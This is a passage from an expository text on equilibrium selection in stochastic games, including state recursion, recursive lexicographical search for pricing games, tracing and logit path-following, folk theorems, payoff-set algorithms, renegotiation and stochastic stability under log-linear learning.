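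The method Iskhakov and colleagues call state recursion starts there. It solves the last state, then the states from which play can only stay put or move to a solved state, and so on back to the start. Two states that can't reach each other, such as the one where only firm 1 has invested and the one where only firm 2 has, can be solved in either order. Each state's stage game can last more than one step because play may stay in that state, which is why $V$ appeared on both sides of the equation above. If play can go back and forth between some states, those states together form one stage game.

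As in ordinary backward induction, picking one equilibrium of each stage game, starting from the end, gives a Markov perfect equilibrium of the whole game. Conversely, any Markov perfect equilibrium, restricted to the later states, is an equilibrium of that part of the game, and at each earlier state its policies form an equilibrium of the stage game that uses those later values. Each Markov perfect equilibrium therefore corresponds to exactly one list of selections, one for each stage game.

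Not every list describes an equilibrium, however, because a selection at a later state may change how many equilibria the earlier ones have.

### Counting through the lists

Recursive lexicographical search writes each list as a number and counts upward. It labels the equilibria of each stage game 0, 1, 2, and so on, with the last stage game's digit on the left and the first's on the right. To get the next list, it adds 1 to the rightmost digit, carrying to the left when that stage game has no more equilibria. The point at which a digit carries can change during the count.

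The Go/Stay game from earlier works as a small example if staying pays 0.8. The mixed equilibrium at step 2 gives each player 0.75, so if it will follow, both players stay, and step 1 has only one equilibrium. Both (A,A) and (B,B) give each player at least 1, so if either will follow, step 1 has three equilibria. The count runs as follows:

| List | Step 2 | Step 1 | Equilibria at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
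| 00 | Mixed | Both stay | 1 |
| 10 | (A,A) | Both stay | 3 |
| 11 | (A,A) | Both go | 3 |
| 12 | (A,A) | Both randomise | 3 |
| 20 | (B,B) | Both stay | 3 |
| 21 | (B,B) | Both go | 3 |
| 22 | (B,B) | Both randomise | 3 |

When the left digit is 0, the right digit can only be 0, so the search goes straight from 00 to 10. It skips 01 and 02, which don't correspond to any equilibrium. After 22 neither digit can rise, and the search stops with seven equilibria.

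The search also avoids repeating work. When only the right digit changes, it solves nothing, because no earlier step depends on step 1. When the left digit changes, it solves step 1 again but not step 2. The whole count takes four stage-game solutions, instead of the 14 needed to solve both steps for every list. In the pricing game, Iskhakov and colleagues found that re-solving only the affected states cut the running time roughly in half. Because the search skips lists that don't exist, its running time grows in proportion to the number of equilibria, not the much larger number of possible lists.

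### Hundreds of millions of equilibria

To apply the search, Iskhakov and colleagues restricted costs to a few evenly spaced levels. More than one equilibrium can arise only at states where both firms' costs are above that of the best technology. On a laptop, the version with simultaneous investment gave these results:

| Cost levels | States | States that can have several equilibria | Equilibria of the whole game | Running time |
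|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the example above) | 5 | 1 | 3 | By hand |
| 3 | 14 | 5 | 127 | 0.008 seconds |
| 4 | 30 | 14 | 46,707 | 0.334 seconds |
| 5 | 55 | 30 | 192,736,405 | 45 minutes |

If a sixth level multiplied the running time by as much as the fifth did, the search would take about eight months.

The equilibria differ greatly in how they divide the profit. *The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost‐Reducing Investments* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2018) proves that the possible payoffs fill a triangle. At two of its corners one firm earns the full monopoly profit and the other earns nothing, and at the third both earn nothing, as in the small example. Most of the equilibria treat the two firms differently, so a researcher who computes only symmetric ones, as is common in empirical work on industries, would miss nearly all of them.

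Most of the equilibria also involve leapfrogging, in which the firm with the higher cost invests and overtakes the leader. In 1994, Michael Riordan and David Salant conjectured that in a similar setting one firm would generally make all the investments. Which firm invests matters to customers because the price equals the higher of the two costs. The price stays the same if the leader invests, but drops to the old leader's cost if the other firm overtakes it.

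Small changes in the rules can remove most of the equilibria. If the firms in the small example take turns to invest, only one equilibrium remains. Each firm invests as soon as its turn comes, since waiting can only delay the payoff of 6 or lose it to the rival. Iskhakov and colleagues also found a unique equilibrium in larger versions where firms take turns and the technology improves in every period. If the technology and the right to invest both change at random, there are many equilibria again, more than three million with six cost levels. But the monopoly and zero-profit equilibria are gone, and all the payoffs lie strictly inside the triangle.

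### Following equilibria as a parameter changes

The pricing game has many equilibria because its stage games do. Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and Satterthwaite (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*, studied an industry that has multiple equilibria for a different reason. Two firms sell competing products, and each sale adds to the seller's know-how and lowers its costs. Firms can also lose know-how, with a probability that depends on a forgetting parameter. Once the firms' continuation values are fixed, each state has only one equilibrium pair of prices, so the multiple equilibria must come from different continuation values.

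If firms never forget, the state only moves forward, every stage game has one equilibrium, and so does the whole game. If they can forget, the state can move back, and the value of each state depends on the values of the others. The firms' expectations can then reinforce one another. If both expect a leader to defend its lead with low prices, a lead is valuable, and evenly matched firms start a price war to gain it. If they expect milder competition, a lead is worth less and prices stay higher. For some parameter values there are as many as nine equilibria.

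Recursive lexicographical search can't break this game into small pieces. Besanko and colleagues instead used a homotopy method, which starts from a version of the game that is easy to solve and follows its solution as a parameter gradually changes. They started with no forgetting and traced the equilibrium as the forgetting parameter rose. The path can bend back, with the parameter falling for a while before rising again, so it passes through several equilibria at the same parameter value. They proved that the standard iterative algorithm can't reach the equilibria on the stretches where the parameter falls. Such an algorithm therefore selects among equilibria by accident, as Ulrich Doraszelski and Ariel Pakes had warned in 2007.

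Path-following can miss equilibria too, since some lie on paths that never meet the starting path. Iskhakov and colleagues show this in their alternating-move game by adding random private costs to the firms' investment decisions. When these costs vary widely, the game has one equilibrium. As the variation shrinks, that equilibrium's path branches repeatedly, and new paths appear that are not connected to it. Iskhakov and colleagues suggest using path-following on the individual stage games, which have few equilibria, and recursive search to combine the results.

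### Following one path to a single answer

Following a path can also be a way to select an equilibrium. *Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Herings and Peeters, 2000) extends the linear tracing procedure, which Harsanyi and Selten proposed for one-step games in 1988, to stochastic games. All players start with the same prior, a guess about how each player will behave in each state. For each $t$ between 0 and 1, the procedure considers a modified game in which every player believes that the others follow the prior with probability $1-t$ and their chosen policies with probability $t$. At $t=0$ each player chooses its best response to the prior, and at $t=1$ the modified game is the original game. The procedure follows the equilibrium of the modified game from $t=0$ to $t=1$ and selects the equilibrium it reaches there.

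In the A/B game from step 2, player 1 prefers A if it thinks player 2 will choose A with probability above 1/4, and player 2 prefers A if it thinks player 1 will choose A with probability above 3/4. Suppose the prior gives player 1 probability 0.5 of choosing A and player 2 probability 0.6. At $t=0$ player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B. As $t$ rises, each player gives more weight to the other's actual choice. Player 2's belief that player 1 will choose A is $0.5 + 0.5t$, which reaches 3/4 at $t = 0.5$. Player 1's belief that player 2 will choose A is $0.6(1-t)$, which would reach 1/4 only at $t \approx 0.58$. Player 2 therefore switches to A before player 1 would switch to B, and the procedure selects (A,A).

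If the prior gives players 1 and 2 probabilities $p$ and $q$ of choosing A, the procedure selects (A,A) when $p+q$ is above 1 and (B,B) when it is below 1. When the sum is exactly 1, as with a uniform prior, both players reach their thresholds at the same moment and the procedure has no unique path.

Herings and Peeters prove that such ties are exceptional. For almost all games and priors, the equilibria of the modified games form curves that never branch, and any curve with ends has them at $t=0$ or $t=1$. Each player has only one best response to the prior, so there is only one end at $t=0$. The curve that starts there can't return to $t=0$, so it must finish at $t=1$, at an equilibrium of the original game, which is the one selected. Curves with both ends at $t=1$ join the other equilibria in pairs, so the total number is odd.

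The procedure selects a unique equilibrium only for a given prior. Herings and Peeters generated five random games with two states and three players, ran the procedure from five random priors in each, and found an average of 1.6 different equilibria per game. The answer can also depend on how the procedure handles time. For example, a player who finds the others following the prior today might or might not expect them to follow it tomorrow. Herings and Peeters describe at least four ways to extend the one-step procedure, and in most of their work they assume that a player's beliefs carry no information from one period to the next. Their later paper *Equilibrium Selection in Stochastic Games* (2003) shows that exactly one of the extensions they consider both agrees with Harsanyi and Selten's version and keeps beliefs stationary.

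*The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure* adds penalty terms that keep every action's probability above zero along the path. This extends the guarantee from almost all games to every discounted stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. The keep/send game has only one stationary equilibrium, so the procedure must end there, at the probabilities 2/3 and 5/12, which value iteration never reaches. The guarantee doesn't limit the length of the path, though, and the hardness results for stationary equilibria suggest that the path is very long in some games.

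### Logit paths

Another method replaces the prior with random errors. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better actions more often but not always. In the logit version for stochastic games, player $i$ chooses action $a_i$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{\lambda Q_i(s,a_i)}}{\sum_{b_i} e^{\lambda Q_i(s,b_i)}},$$

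where $Q_i(s,a_i)$ is the expected Q-value of $a_i$ given that everyone else also errs, now and later. At $\lambda=0$ all actions are equally likely. As $\lambda$ grows the errors shrink, and the method follows the solution from $\lambda=0$ towards a Markov perfect equilibrium. The private costs that Iskhakov and colleagues added to the pricing game lead to the same formula, with $\lambda$ equal to one divided by the size of the random costs.

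The logit path needs no prior, but its starting point depends on how the actions are listed. In the A/B game the players' situations mirror each other, and the symmetric path leads to the mixed equilibrium. If player 1's action A appears under two names, the path starts with player 1 choosing A two-thirds of the time and leads to (A,A). Duplicating player 2's action B instead leads to (B,B), although neither change affects what the players can do.

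### Whether separate players reach the same answer

Players who run the same path-following procedure on the same game, from the same starting point, get the same equilibrium. But if player 1 uses a prior in which $p+q$ is 1.02 and player 2 uses one in which it is 0.98, player 1 plays A, player 2 plays B, and both get 0. Harsanyi and Selten assume that all players use the same theory to form their priors. Players therefore have to agree on a prior instead of an equilibrium, which is easier if they can settle it in advance for many games at once.

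They also need nearly identical estimates of the payoffs. With a prior that treats all actions as equally likely, the tracing procedure selects (B,B) when player 1's payoff from (A,A) is 2.99 and (A,A) when that payoff is 3.01. The procedure therefore still has the jump that caused problems for Nash Q-learning.

Complete enumeration gives all players the same set of equilibria and lets them apply a criterion to the whole game. For example, in the earlier Go/Stay game with a third option C, a search through all the lists finds the equilibrium in which both go and then play (C,C), which the welfare-maximising rule at step 2 missed.

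### The limits of enumeration

The search works best when the state only moves forward. In many industry models, firms can enter, leave and enter again, so the state can return to an earlier one. A researcher can merge the states in a loop into one stage game, but then has to find all the equilibria of that larger game by other means. Merging the two states of the keep/send game, for example, gives back the whole game. If a solver finds only some equilibria of each stage game, the search still combines them correctly, but the list may be incomplete.

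The difficulty is that the number of equilibria can grow exponentially, as Bowling and Veloso pointed out, and no method that lists equilibria one by one can avoid this. A large state space is not a problem in itself: Iskhakov and colleagues could solve versions with alternating moves and several million states because those had few equilibria.

The list also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players should use. If the firms start out identical, every equilibrium that favours one firm has a mirror image that favours the other, and a criterion that treats the firms alike can't choose between them. In the small example, the only equilibrium that treats them alike gives each an expected payoff of zero. Using a shared coin flip to decide which firm invests would give each an expected 3, but the firms would have to agree to use it. If each firm instead picks its favourite equilibrium from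 the complete list, both invest and each loses 3.

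## Cooperation that depends on switching between equilibria

Players who know every equilibrium still have to choose which one to play, and their choice can depend on what has happened. They can agree to play a good equilibrium as a reward for cooperating and a poor one as a punishment for not cooperating. When cooperation depends on this agreement, a rule that always selects the same equilibrium makes both players worse off because it removes the reward and the punishment.

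### Seven each or four each

Two players play a prisoner's dilemma (C means cooperate, D means defect) at step 1 and a coordination game at step 2, with no discounting.

| Step 1 | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Step 2 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs at step 2 are the same whatever happened at step 1, but the state records whether anyone defected. On its own, step 1 has one equilibrium, (D,D), because D yields 1 more than C against either action. Step 2 has three: (A,A), (B,B), and a mixed one in which each player chooses A with probability 1/4 and has an expected payoff of 0.75.

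Suppose the players will choose (A,A) if both cooperated and (B,B) if anyone defected. The stage game at step 1 is then:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 7, 7 | 1, 6 |
| D | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 now and loses 2 later, so (C,C) is an equilibrium and pays 7 each. If the players will choose (A,A) whatever happens, every cell of step 1 simply rises by 3:

| | C | D |
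|---|---|---|
| C | 7, 7 | 3, 8 |
| D | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

Defection is again better against either action, and both players get 4.

In general, cooperation is an equilibrium only if the continuation value after cooperation exceeds the value after defection by at least 1. A rule that depends only on the payoffs of the current stage game can't create this difference. The two states at step 2 have identical payoffs, so the rule selects the same equilibrium in both and the two continuation values are equal. Each player then gets 1 at step 1 and at most 3 at step 2. This applies to payoff dominance, risk dominance and the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, all of which select (A,A) in both states. To support cooperation, a rule must also depend on which state the players are in.

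The exhaustive search from the pricing game does find the cooperative outcome, because it selects an equilibrium separately at each state. With three equilibria in each of two states, there are nine combinations. In seven of them, the continuation values are too close together to support cooperation, so (D,D) is the only equilibrium at step 1. In the other two, (A,A) follows cooperation and a worse equilibrium follows defection, so step 1 has three equilibria. The whole game therefore has 13 Markov perfect equilibria, two of which give each player a payoff of 7.

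The players also have to agree on the switch. If player 1 expects (A,A) whatever happens and player 2 expects the switch, player 1 defects at step 1 while player 2 cooperates. Player 2 then plays B against player 1's A, and player 1 ends up with 5 and player 2 with 0.

### Two states with the same stage game

Switching between equilibria can sustain cooperation in an endless game, which has no final step. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. The state is a noisy record of the last round. It is good with probability $1-e$ if both players cooperated and $e$ otherwise, where $e$ is a small error probability.

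If the players are patient enough and errors are rare enough, the game has two Markov perfect equilibria. In one, both players always defect. In the other, both cooperate in the good state and defect in the bad one.

Let $\Delta$ be the value of the good state minus the value of the bad one when both players follow the cooperative policy, and let $k = \gamma(1-2e)$. Mutual cooperation raises the chance of a good state next round from $e$ to $1-e$, which is worth $k\Delta$. The good state also gives each player 1 more in the current round, so $\Delta = 1 + k\Delta$, or $\Delta = 1/(1-k)$. A player who defects in the good state gains 1 now and loses $k\Delta = k/(1-k)$ in future value, so cooperation is an equilibrium when $k \ge 1/2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, $k$ is 0.72 and the loss from defecting is about 2.6. The good state is then worth 6.79 to each player and the bad one 3.21,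 compared with 0 in both states if the players always defect.

The state affects neither the rewards nor the transitions, so the Q-values are the same in both states. The players face one stage game with two equilibria, (C,C) and (D,D), and use a different one in each state. If a rule selected the same equilibrium in both states, $\Delta$ would be 0 and the stage game would be the plain prisoner's dilemma, whose only equilibrium is (D,D).

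Arslan and Yüksel's simulations of this game use $e = 0.3$, so $k$ is at most 0.4 and, by the condition above, cooperation is not an equilibrium however patient the players are. When the learners had at least 1,000 steps of experience between policy updates, their policies formed an equilibrium more than 99% of the time, but that equilibrium must have been mutual defection.

### The theorem for finitely repeated games

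A single coordination game at the end can support cooperation in any number of earlier rounds. Suppose the players play the first prisoner's dilemma ten times and then the coordination game once. After any defection, both defect until the last round and then choose (B,B). A player who defects in the tenth round gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in the next, and one who defects earlier also loses 3 in every remaining round of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation throughout is therefore an equilibrium and gives each player 43, compared with 13 if they chose (A,A) at the end whatever happened earlier. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, the gain of 3 would exceed the loss of 2, but two coordination rounds at the end would be enough because they would raise the loss to 4.

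Without a coordination game, the players defect in the last round whatever happened earlier. Cooperation in the second-to-last round therefore earns no reward, and by backward induction they defect in every round.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, turned this idea into a general folk theorem. Folk theorems show that players who interact for long enough can reach almost any payoffs in equilibrium, provided the payoffs are feasible and give each player more than its minimax payoff. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of joint actions produces them. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can.

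The theorem has two conditions, which Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, summarises:

1. The set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. This lets the players punish one of them without hurting the others equally.
2. Every player has at least two Nash equilibria of the one-step game that give it different payoffs.

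Under these conditions, for any feasible payoffs above the minimax levels and any $\varepsilon > 0$, a long enough repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium whose average payoffs are within $\varepsilon$ of them. The 1985 version has no discounting, while Smith's version allows discounting if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

The proof treats early and late deviations differently. After an early deviation, the other players hold the deviator to its minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, then move to a path that gives each punisher more than it would have had by refusing to punish. Near the end too little time remains for this, so the players deter deviations by switching equilibria. They normally spend the last rounds cycling through Nash equilibria that include each player's favourite, but if a player deviates late, they repeat that player's worst equilibrium instead.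 The number of these final rounds doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a long game they hardly affect the average payoff.

Smith shows that the second condition is stronger than necessary. In his three-player example, only player 3 has two different Nash payoffs, 2 and 3. The others can use this difference to make player 3 choose an action it dislikes in the rounds just before the end. Fixing player 3's action lowers player 2's equilibrium payoff from 2 to 1, so the players can reward and punish player 2 as well. Fixing the actions of players 2 and 3 then lowers player 1's equilibrium payoff from 2 to 0, so they can do the same with player 1. Player 2 has more than one possible equilibrium payoff only if the game lasts at least five rounds, and player 1 only if it lasts at least 19. If this process never reaches some player, that player gets its one-step Nash payoff in every equilibrium,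 however long the game is.

An infinite horizon is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example of an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the discount factor starts near 1 and falls gradually towards 1/2. Each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone cooperator gets −3 and a lone defector gets $x$. With a discount factor of 1/2, cooperating forever is worth 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4. If $x$ is 5, defecting eventually gives a player more than cooperating, and cooperation unravels from that point back to the first round. If $x$ is 4, cooperating is always worth slightly more than defecting, so cooperation survives. In their account, cooperation depends on whether the final phase has several equilibria that differ enough to serve as threats.

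### Folk theorems for stochastic games

In a stochastic game a player can also deviate in order to change the state, so punishment is harder to arrange. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved that patient players in an endless game can still reach nearly any feasible payoffs above their minimax levels. Marlats (2015), in *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon*, lists his three main assumptions:

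1. The feasible long-run average payoffs are the same from every starting state.
2. Each player's long-run minimax payoff is the same from every starting state.
3. The set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.

The first two assumptions make the current state unimportant in the long run. The pricing game violates the first, because the firms can never return to their old costs. The keep/send game violates the second. From state 2, player 2 can guarantee itself 1 per step by keeping the game there, but from state 1, player 1 can hold player 2 to 0 forever.

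Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, extend the result to players who see only a noisy public signal of one another's actions. They assume that no single player can stop the game from moving among all its states. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, study games in which the state matters even to patient players. They let the players act more and more often while the state changes no faster, so one state can last for much of the time the players care about. They prove a folk theorem for this case too, with suitably redefined payoff sets.

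Marlats gives two examples that refute the natural guess that Benoit and Krishna's second condition should hold in each state of a finite stochastic game.

In the first, the rewards in each of three states form a prisoner's dilemma, so each state has only one one-step equilibrium, yet the players can cooperate until near the end. Mutual defection yields 2 in the first state, 1 in the second and −2 in the third. If the players have cooperated, they spend the last rounds defecting in the first state. If someone has deviated, they spend those rounds in the second. Over enough rounds, the difference between 2 and 1 deters deviations. The players are rewarded or punished by ending up in different states, rather than by switching between equilibria of the same one-step game.

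The second example also satisfies Dutta's assumptions, and each state has two equilibria with different payoffs for both players, but the folk theorem still fails. In the main state, the row player gets 3 in one equilibrium and 4 in the other. Playing the better equilibrium moves the game to a state where both players lose at least 5, so they can use it only in the last round. The largest possible threat against the row player is therefore a loss of 1. Reaching the target payoffs of (4, 2.5) would require the row player to give up an immediate gain of 2, so in every equilibrium of the full game the players use the worse equilibrium in every round but the last.

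Marlats proves a folk theorem for games that avoid both problems. The theorem requires that, in the limit of long games, some equilibrium payoffs are the same from every starting state, and each player has another equilibrium that gives it less. Marlats acknowledges that checking these conditions requires knowing the equilibria of the long game.

### Carrying a set of payoffs from step to step

Folk theorems show that equilibria exist, but they don't compute them for a given game and discount factor. Computing them is difficult with a payoff-based rule because the rule carries only (3,3) back from step 2 of the first example, and step 1 then gives (4,4). In the 1980s, Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed an alternative for repeated games that carries back every payoff some equilibrium can achieve. They called a set of payoffs self-generating if the players can obtain each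 payoff in it by acting now and receiving a continuation payoff from the same set, without anyone gaining by deviating. Every payoff in a self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff.

In the first example, assume that the players can see a shared signal and remember each other's actions. They can then achieve any equal payoffs from 0.75 to 3 at step 2. Let $w$ be the continuation payoff that each player receives if both follow the agreement at step 1, and suppose that any deviation leads to the worst equilibrium, worth 0.75.

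- (C,C) pays each player $4+w$. Deviating pays 5.75, so $w$ must be at least 1.75, and the players can get from 5.75 to 7 each.
- (D,D) pays each player $1+w$. Deviating pays only 0.75, so any $w$ will do, and the players can get from 1.75 to 4 each.
- (D,C) pays player 1 $5+w$ and player 2 $w$. Player 2 could get 1.75 by defecting, so $w$ must be at least 1.75, and the payoffs run from (6.75, 1.75) to (8, 3). For (C,D) the players swap places.

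The weighted averages of these payoffs fill a hexagon with corners at (7, 7), (8, 3), (6.75, 1.75), (1.75, 1.75), (1.75, 6.75) and (3, 8). The corner at (8, 3) comes from an equilibrium in which player 1 defects and player 2 still cooperates, because player 2 would lose the good equilibrium at step 2 by retaliating.

Murray and Gordon, in *Multi-Robot Negotiation*, brought this approach to general-sum stochastic games, and Mac Dermed and Isbell, in *Solving Stochastic Games*, gave a version with bounded error. Their algorithm stores a set of payoffs for each state and updates it as follows:

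1. For each joint action, choose a payoff from the set of every possible next state. Average these payoffs using the transition probabilities, discount the result and add the immediate reward. Doing this for every possible choice gives the set of payoffs that the joint action can lead to.
2. Consider every signal that draws both a joint action and one of its payoffs. Keep those that no player gains by disobeying, given that disobedience leads to that player's punishment payoff.
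3. Make the expected payoffs of the remaining signals the state's new set.

The sets start out large enough to contain every possible payoff and can only shrink, so they settle even where value iteration cycles. In the quitting game with a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the set for the first player's state settles on a triangle with corners at (1, −2), (1.8, −0.9) and (1, −0.5). At the first corner, the first player quits at once. At the second, the first player sends the game on and the second player quits. At the third, the first player keeps sending the game on, the second player is supposed to quit when a signal comes, and the first player quits if the second disobeys.

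The exact method may never finish, because a tiny change in one set can cause a large change in another, and a set may need an unlimited number of corners. Mac Dermed and Isbell therefore stop once no set changes by more than $\varepsilon$, so no player can gain more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating. They also replace each set with a simpler shape that contains it, so they never discard a true equilibrium.

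The running time grows linearly with the number of states but steeply with the number of joint actions. The 2009 algorithm could handle about 15 joint actions and at most four players. In *Quick Polytope Approximation of all Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, MacDermed, Narayan and colleagues made the algorithm about 240 times faster on test games with ten states, two players and two actions per player. In their version, every set's faces point in the same fixed directions, so the algorithm stores only how far out each face lies. The running time still grows exponentially with the number of players and with the precision.

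Some approximation is probably unavoidable. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) studies the problem of deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff in a specified range. No algorithm can solve this problem for all stochastic games. For discounted games, it is at least as hard as a problem that no known algorithm solves.

The choice of punishment also affects how to interpret the sets. Mac Dermed and Isbell's implementation assumes that after a defection all the other players minimise the defector's payoff for the rest of the game. This punishment is easy to compute because it is the solution to a zero-sum game, which has a single value. But it may also lower the punishers' own payoffs, giving them a reason to stop. MacDermed and colleagues suggest letting the algorithm choose punishments from among the equilibrium payoffs, which would rule out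 such threats.

The players still have to agree on one point in the set. Murray and Gordon add a negotiation procedure for this, while MacDermed and colleagues assume that the players can talk and describe selection without communication as an open problem. After the players agree, the algorithm can compute a joint action for the current step and a continuation payoff for each possible outcome. The continuation payoff for the outcome that occurs becomes the target at the next step. In the first example, the point (7, 7) means (C,C) now, then (3, 3) if both cooperated and a lower payoff if anyone did not. The target payoff therefore serves the same purpose as the record of defection in the state.

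### Would the players carry out the punishment?

After a defection in the first example, both players would prefer (A,A), which gives each 3, to the planned (B,B), which gives each 1. The defector can propose playing (A,A) anyway, and the other player has the same reason to accept. If both foresee this at step 1, they expect no penalty for defecting, so both defect and get 4 each. An algorithm that recomputes the best equilibrium at every step also removes the penalty, even if the players never talk, because it ignores the earlier defection.

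One reply is that a player can't switch to A alone, since playing A against B yields 0, so the players would have to communicate and trust each other. This reply isn't strong here, because a player who intends to play B gains nothing by persuading the other to play A. Both can therefore believe a proposal to play A. The reply is stronger if the players can't communicate after a defection, or if they fixed their strategies before the game began.

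A better reply is to choose punishments that the injured player prefers. Suppose step 2 is instead a battle of the sexes in which (A,A) pays (4, 1) and (B,B) pays (1, 4). If the players made the same choice at step 1, a shared coin selects one of the two equilibria, which is worth 2.5 each. If only one defected, they use the equilibrium that the other player prefers. The stage game at step 1 becomes:

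| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 6.5, 6.5 | 4, 6 |
| D | 6, 4 | 3.5, 3.5 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so (D,D) is no longer an equilibrium at step 1. An injured player who is due 4 has no reason to renegotiate. The payoffs in each step 2 equilibrium add up to 5, the highest total possible there, so no change of plan can benefit both players.

Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, asked which payoffs survive renegotiation as the game gets longer. They found that the limit is either a single payoff for each player or a connected range of efficient outcomes, where no player can do better without another doing worse. The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma falls in the first case, since its only equilibrium is constant defection. In the second case, renegotiation removes the inefficient outcomes but still leaves the players several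 efficient ones to choose from.

Punishing only the defector requires the players to agree on who defected. If each believes the other defected, each plays its part of its own favourite equilibrium at step 2, and both get 0.

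## Learning rules designed to reach a chosen equilibrium

Some learning rules lead players to agree on an equilibrium without relying on anything outside the game, such as the coin, convention or conversation in the earlier examples. Under these rules, players make occasional errors, and some equilibria take larger errors to leave than others. In the long run, the players spend nearly all their time in the equilibria that are hardest to leave, so a designer can influence which one they reach by choosing when and how often they err.

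### How small errors select an equilibrium

In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen player reconsiders its action in each round while the others repeat theirs. The player chooses action $a_i$ with probability proportional to $e^{U_i(a_i,\,a_{-i})/\tau}$, where $U_i$ is its payoff and $\tau$ is the temperature. This is the logit formula from the section on the pricing game, with $\tau$ in place of $1/\lambda$. At a high temperature the player chooses almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always plays its best response.

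In the stag hunt from the first section, two hunters get 4 each from the stag, a hunter who goes for the hare always gets 3, and a lone stag hunter gets 1. If both are hunting the stag, a hunter who reconsiders compares 4 with 3 and switches to the hare with probability $1/(1+e^{1/\tau})$. If both are hunting hares, the hunter compares 3 with 1 and switches to the stag with probability $1/(1+e^{2/\tau})$. At a temperature of $\tau = 0.25$, these probabilities are 0.018 and 0.0003. After one hunter switches, the next to reconsider nearly always makes their choices match again, either by undoing the switch or by copying it, so about half of all switches move the pair to the other equilibrium. On average, the pair moves from stag to hare after about 110 rounds and from hare to stag after about 6,000.

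The resistance of a transition measures how unlikely it becomes as errors vanish. An error that costs a player $r$ has a probability of about $e^{-r/\tau}$, and its resistance is $r$. Leaving the stag therefore has resistance 1 and leaving the hare has resistance 2. The lower the temperature, the larger the difference this makes:

| Temperature | Both hunt hares | Both hunt the stag | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
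| 1 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 0.1% |

An outcome is stochastically stable if its long-run frequency stays bounded above zero as the error rate shrinks to zero. Here only the hare equilibrium is stochastically stable, although it gives both hunters a lower payoff.

These frequencies come from a potential, a function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. In the stag hunt, the potential is 0 when both hunt hares, −1 when both hunt the stag and −2 when they choose differently. In a game with a potential $\Phi$, log-linear learning visits each joint action with a frequency proportional to $e^{\Phi/\tau}$, so it selects the joint action with the highest potential as errors vanish. *Stochastic stability in spatial games* explains that in games with two options this is the risk-dominant equilibrium.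 With three options, one that risk-dominates each of the others may still not be stable.

Many games have no potential, but resistances still determine which outcomes are stable. A tree for an equilibrium is a set of arrows between equilibria that leads from every other equilibrium to that one, and its total resistance is the sum of the resistances along its arrows. The stable equilibrium is the one whose tree has the lowest total resistance. In the stag hunt, the tree leading to the hare equilibrium has a total of 1 and the tree leading to the stag equilibrium has a total of 2, so the hare equilibrium is stable. *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems* (2017) uses these trees to find which outcomes an adversary can make stable in a network of players by posing as one of their neighbours. With the adversary present, the game no longer has a potential.

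A different attitude to risk can reverse the selection. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) gives players a risk parameter $\beta$, which is positive if they like risk and negative if they dislike it. Players value a gamble over payoffs $u$ at $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta u}]$, the standard entropic formula. The paper proves that each game in which the payoff-dominant action is the riskier one has a threshold value of $\beta$. A large population settles on the payoff-dominant equilibrium above the threshold and on the safe one below it. In the stag hunt, the threshold is the $\beta$ at which a hunter values the stag and the hare equally when the partner is equally likely to choose either, about 0.48. Risk-neutral hunters ($\beta = 0$) are below it and settle on the hare.

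Stochastic stability describes only long-run behaviour, which can take a very long time to emerge. At a temperature of 0.1, a pair that starts out hunting the stag takes about 44,000 rounds to abandon it, and a pair that starts out hunting hares takes nearly a billion. Rules with the same stable outcomes can also reach them differently. In *Path to Stochastic Stability*, Jaleel and Shamma (2018) find that log-linear learning and Metropolis learning, which share the same stable outcomes, take distinctly different paths in a sensor-coverage game. *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) analyses how quickly log-linear learning gets close to a good equilibrium, including when payoffs are noisy or players get less feedback.

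### Selecting at every state

Log-linear learning needs a fixed game, but in a stochastic game the payoffs of each stage game depend on the players' later actions, which they are still learning. *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments* (2021) notes that it is unclear in general how to apply resistance trees when a game depends on its history.

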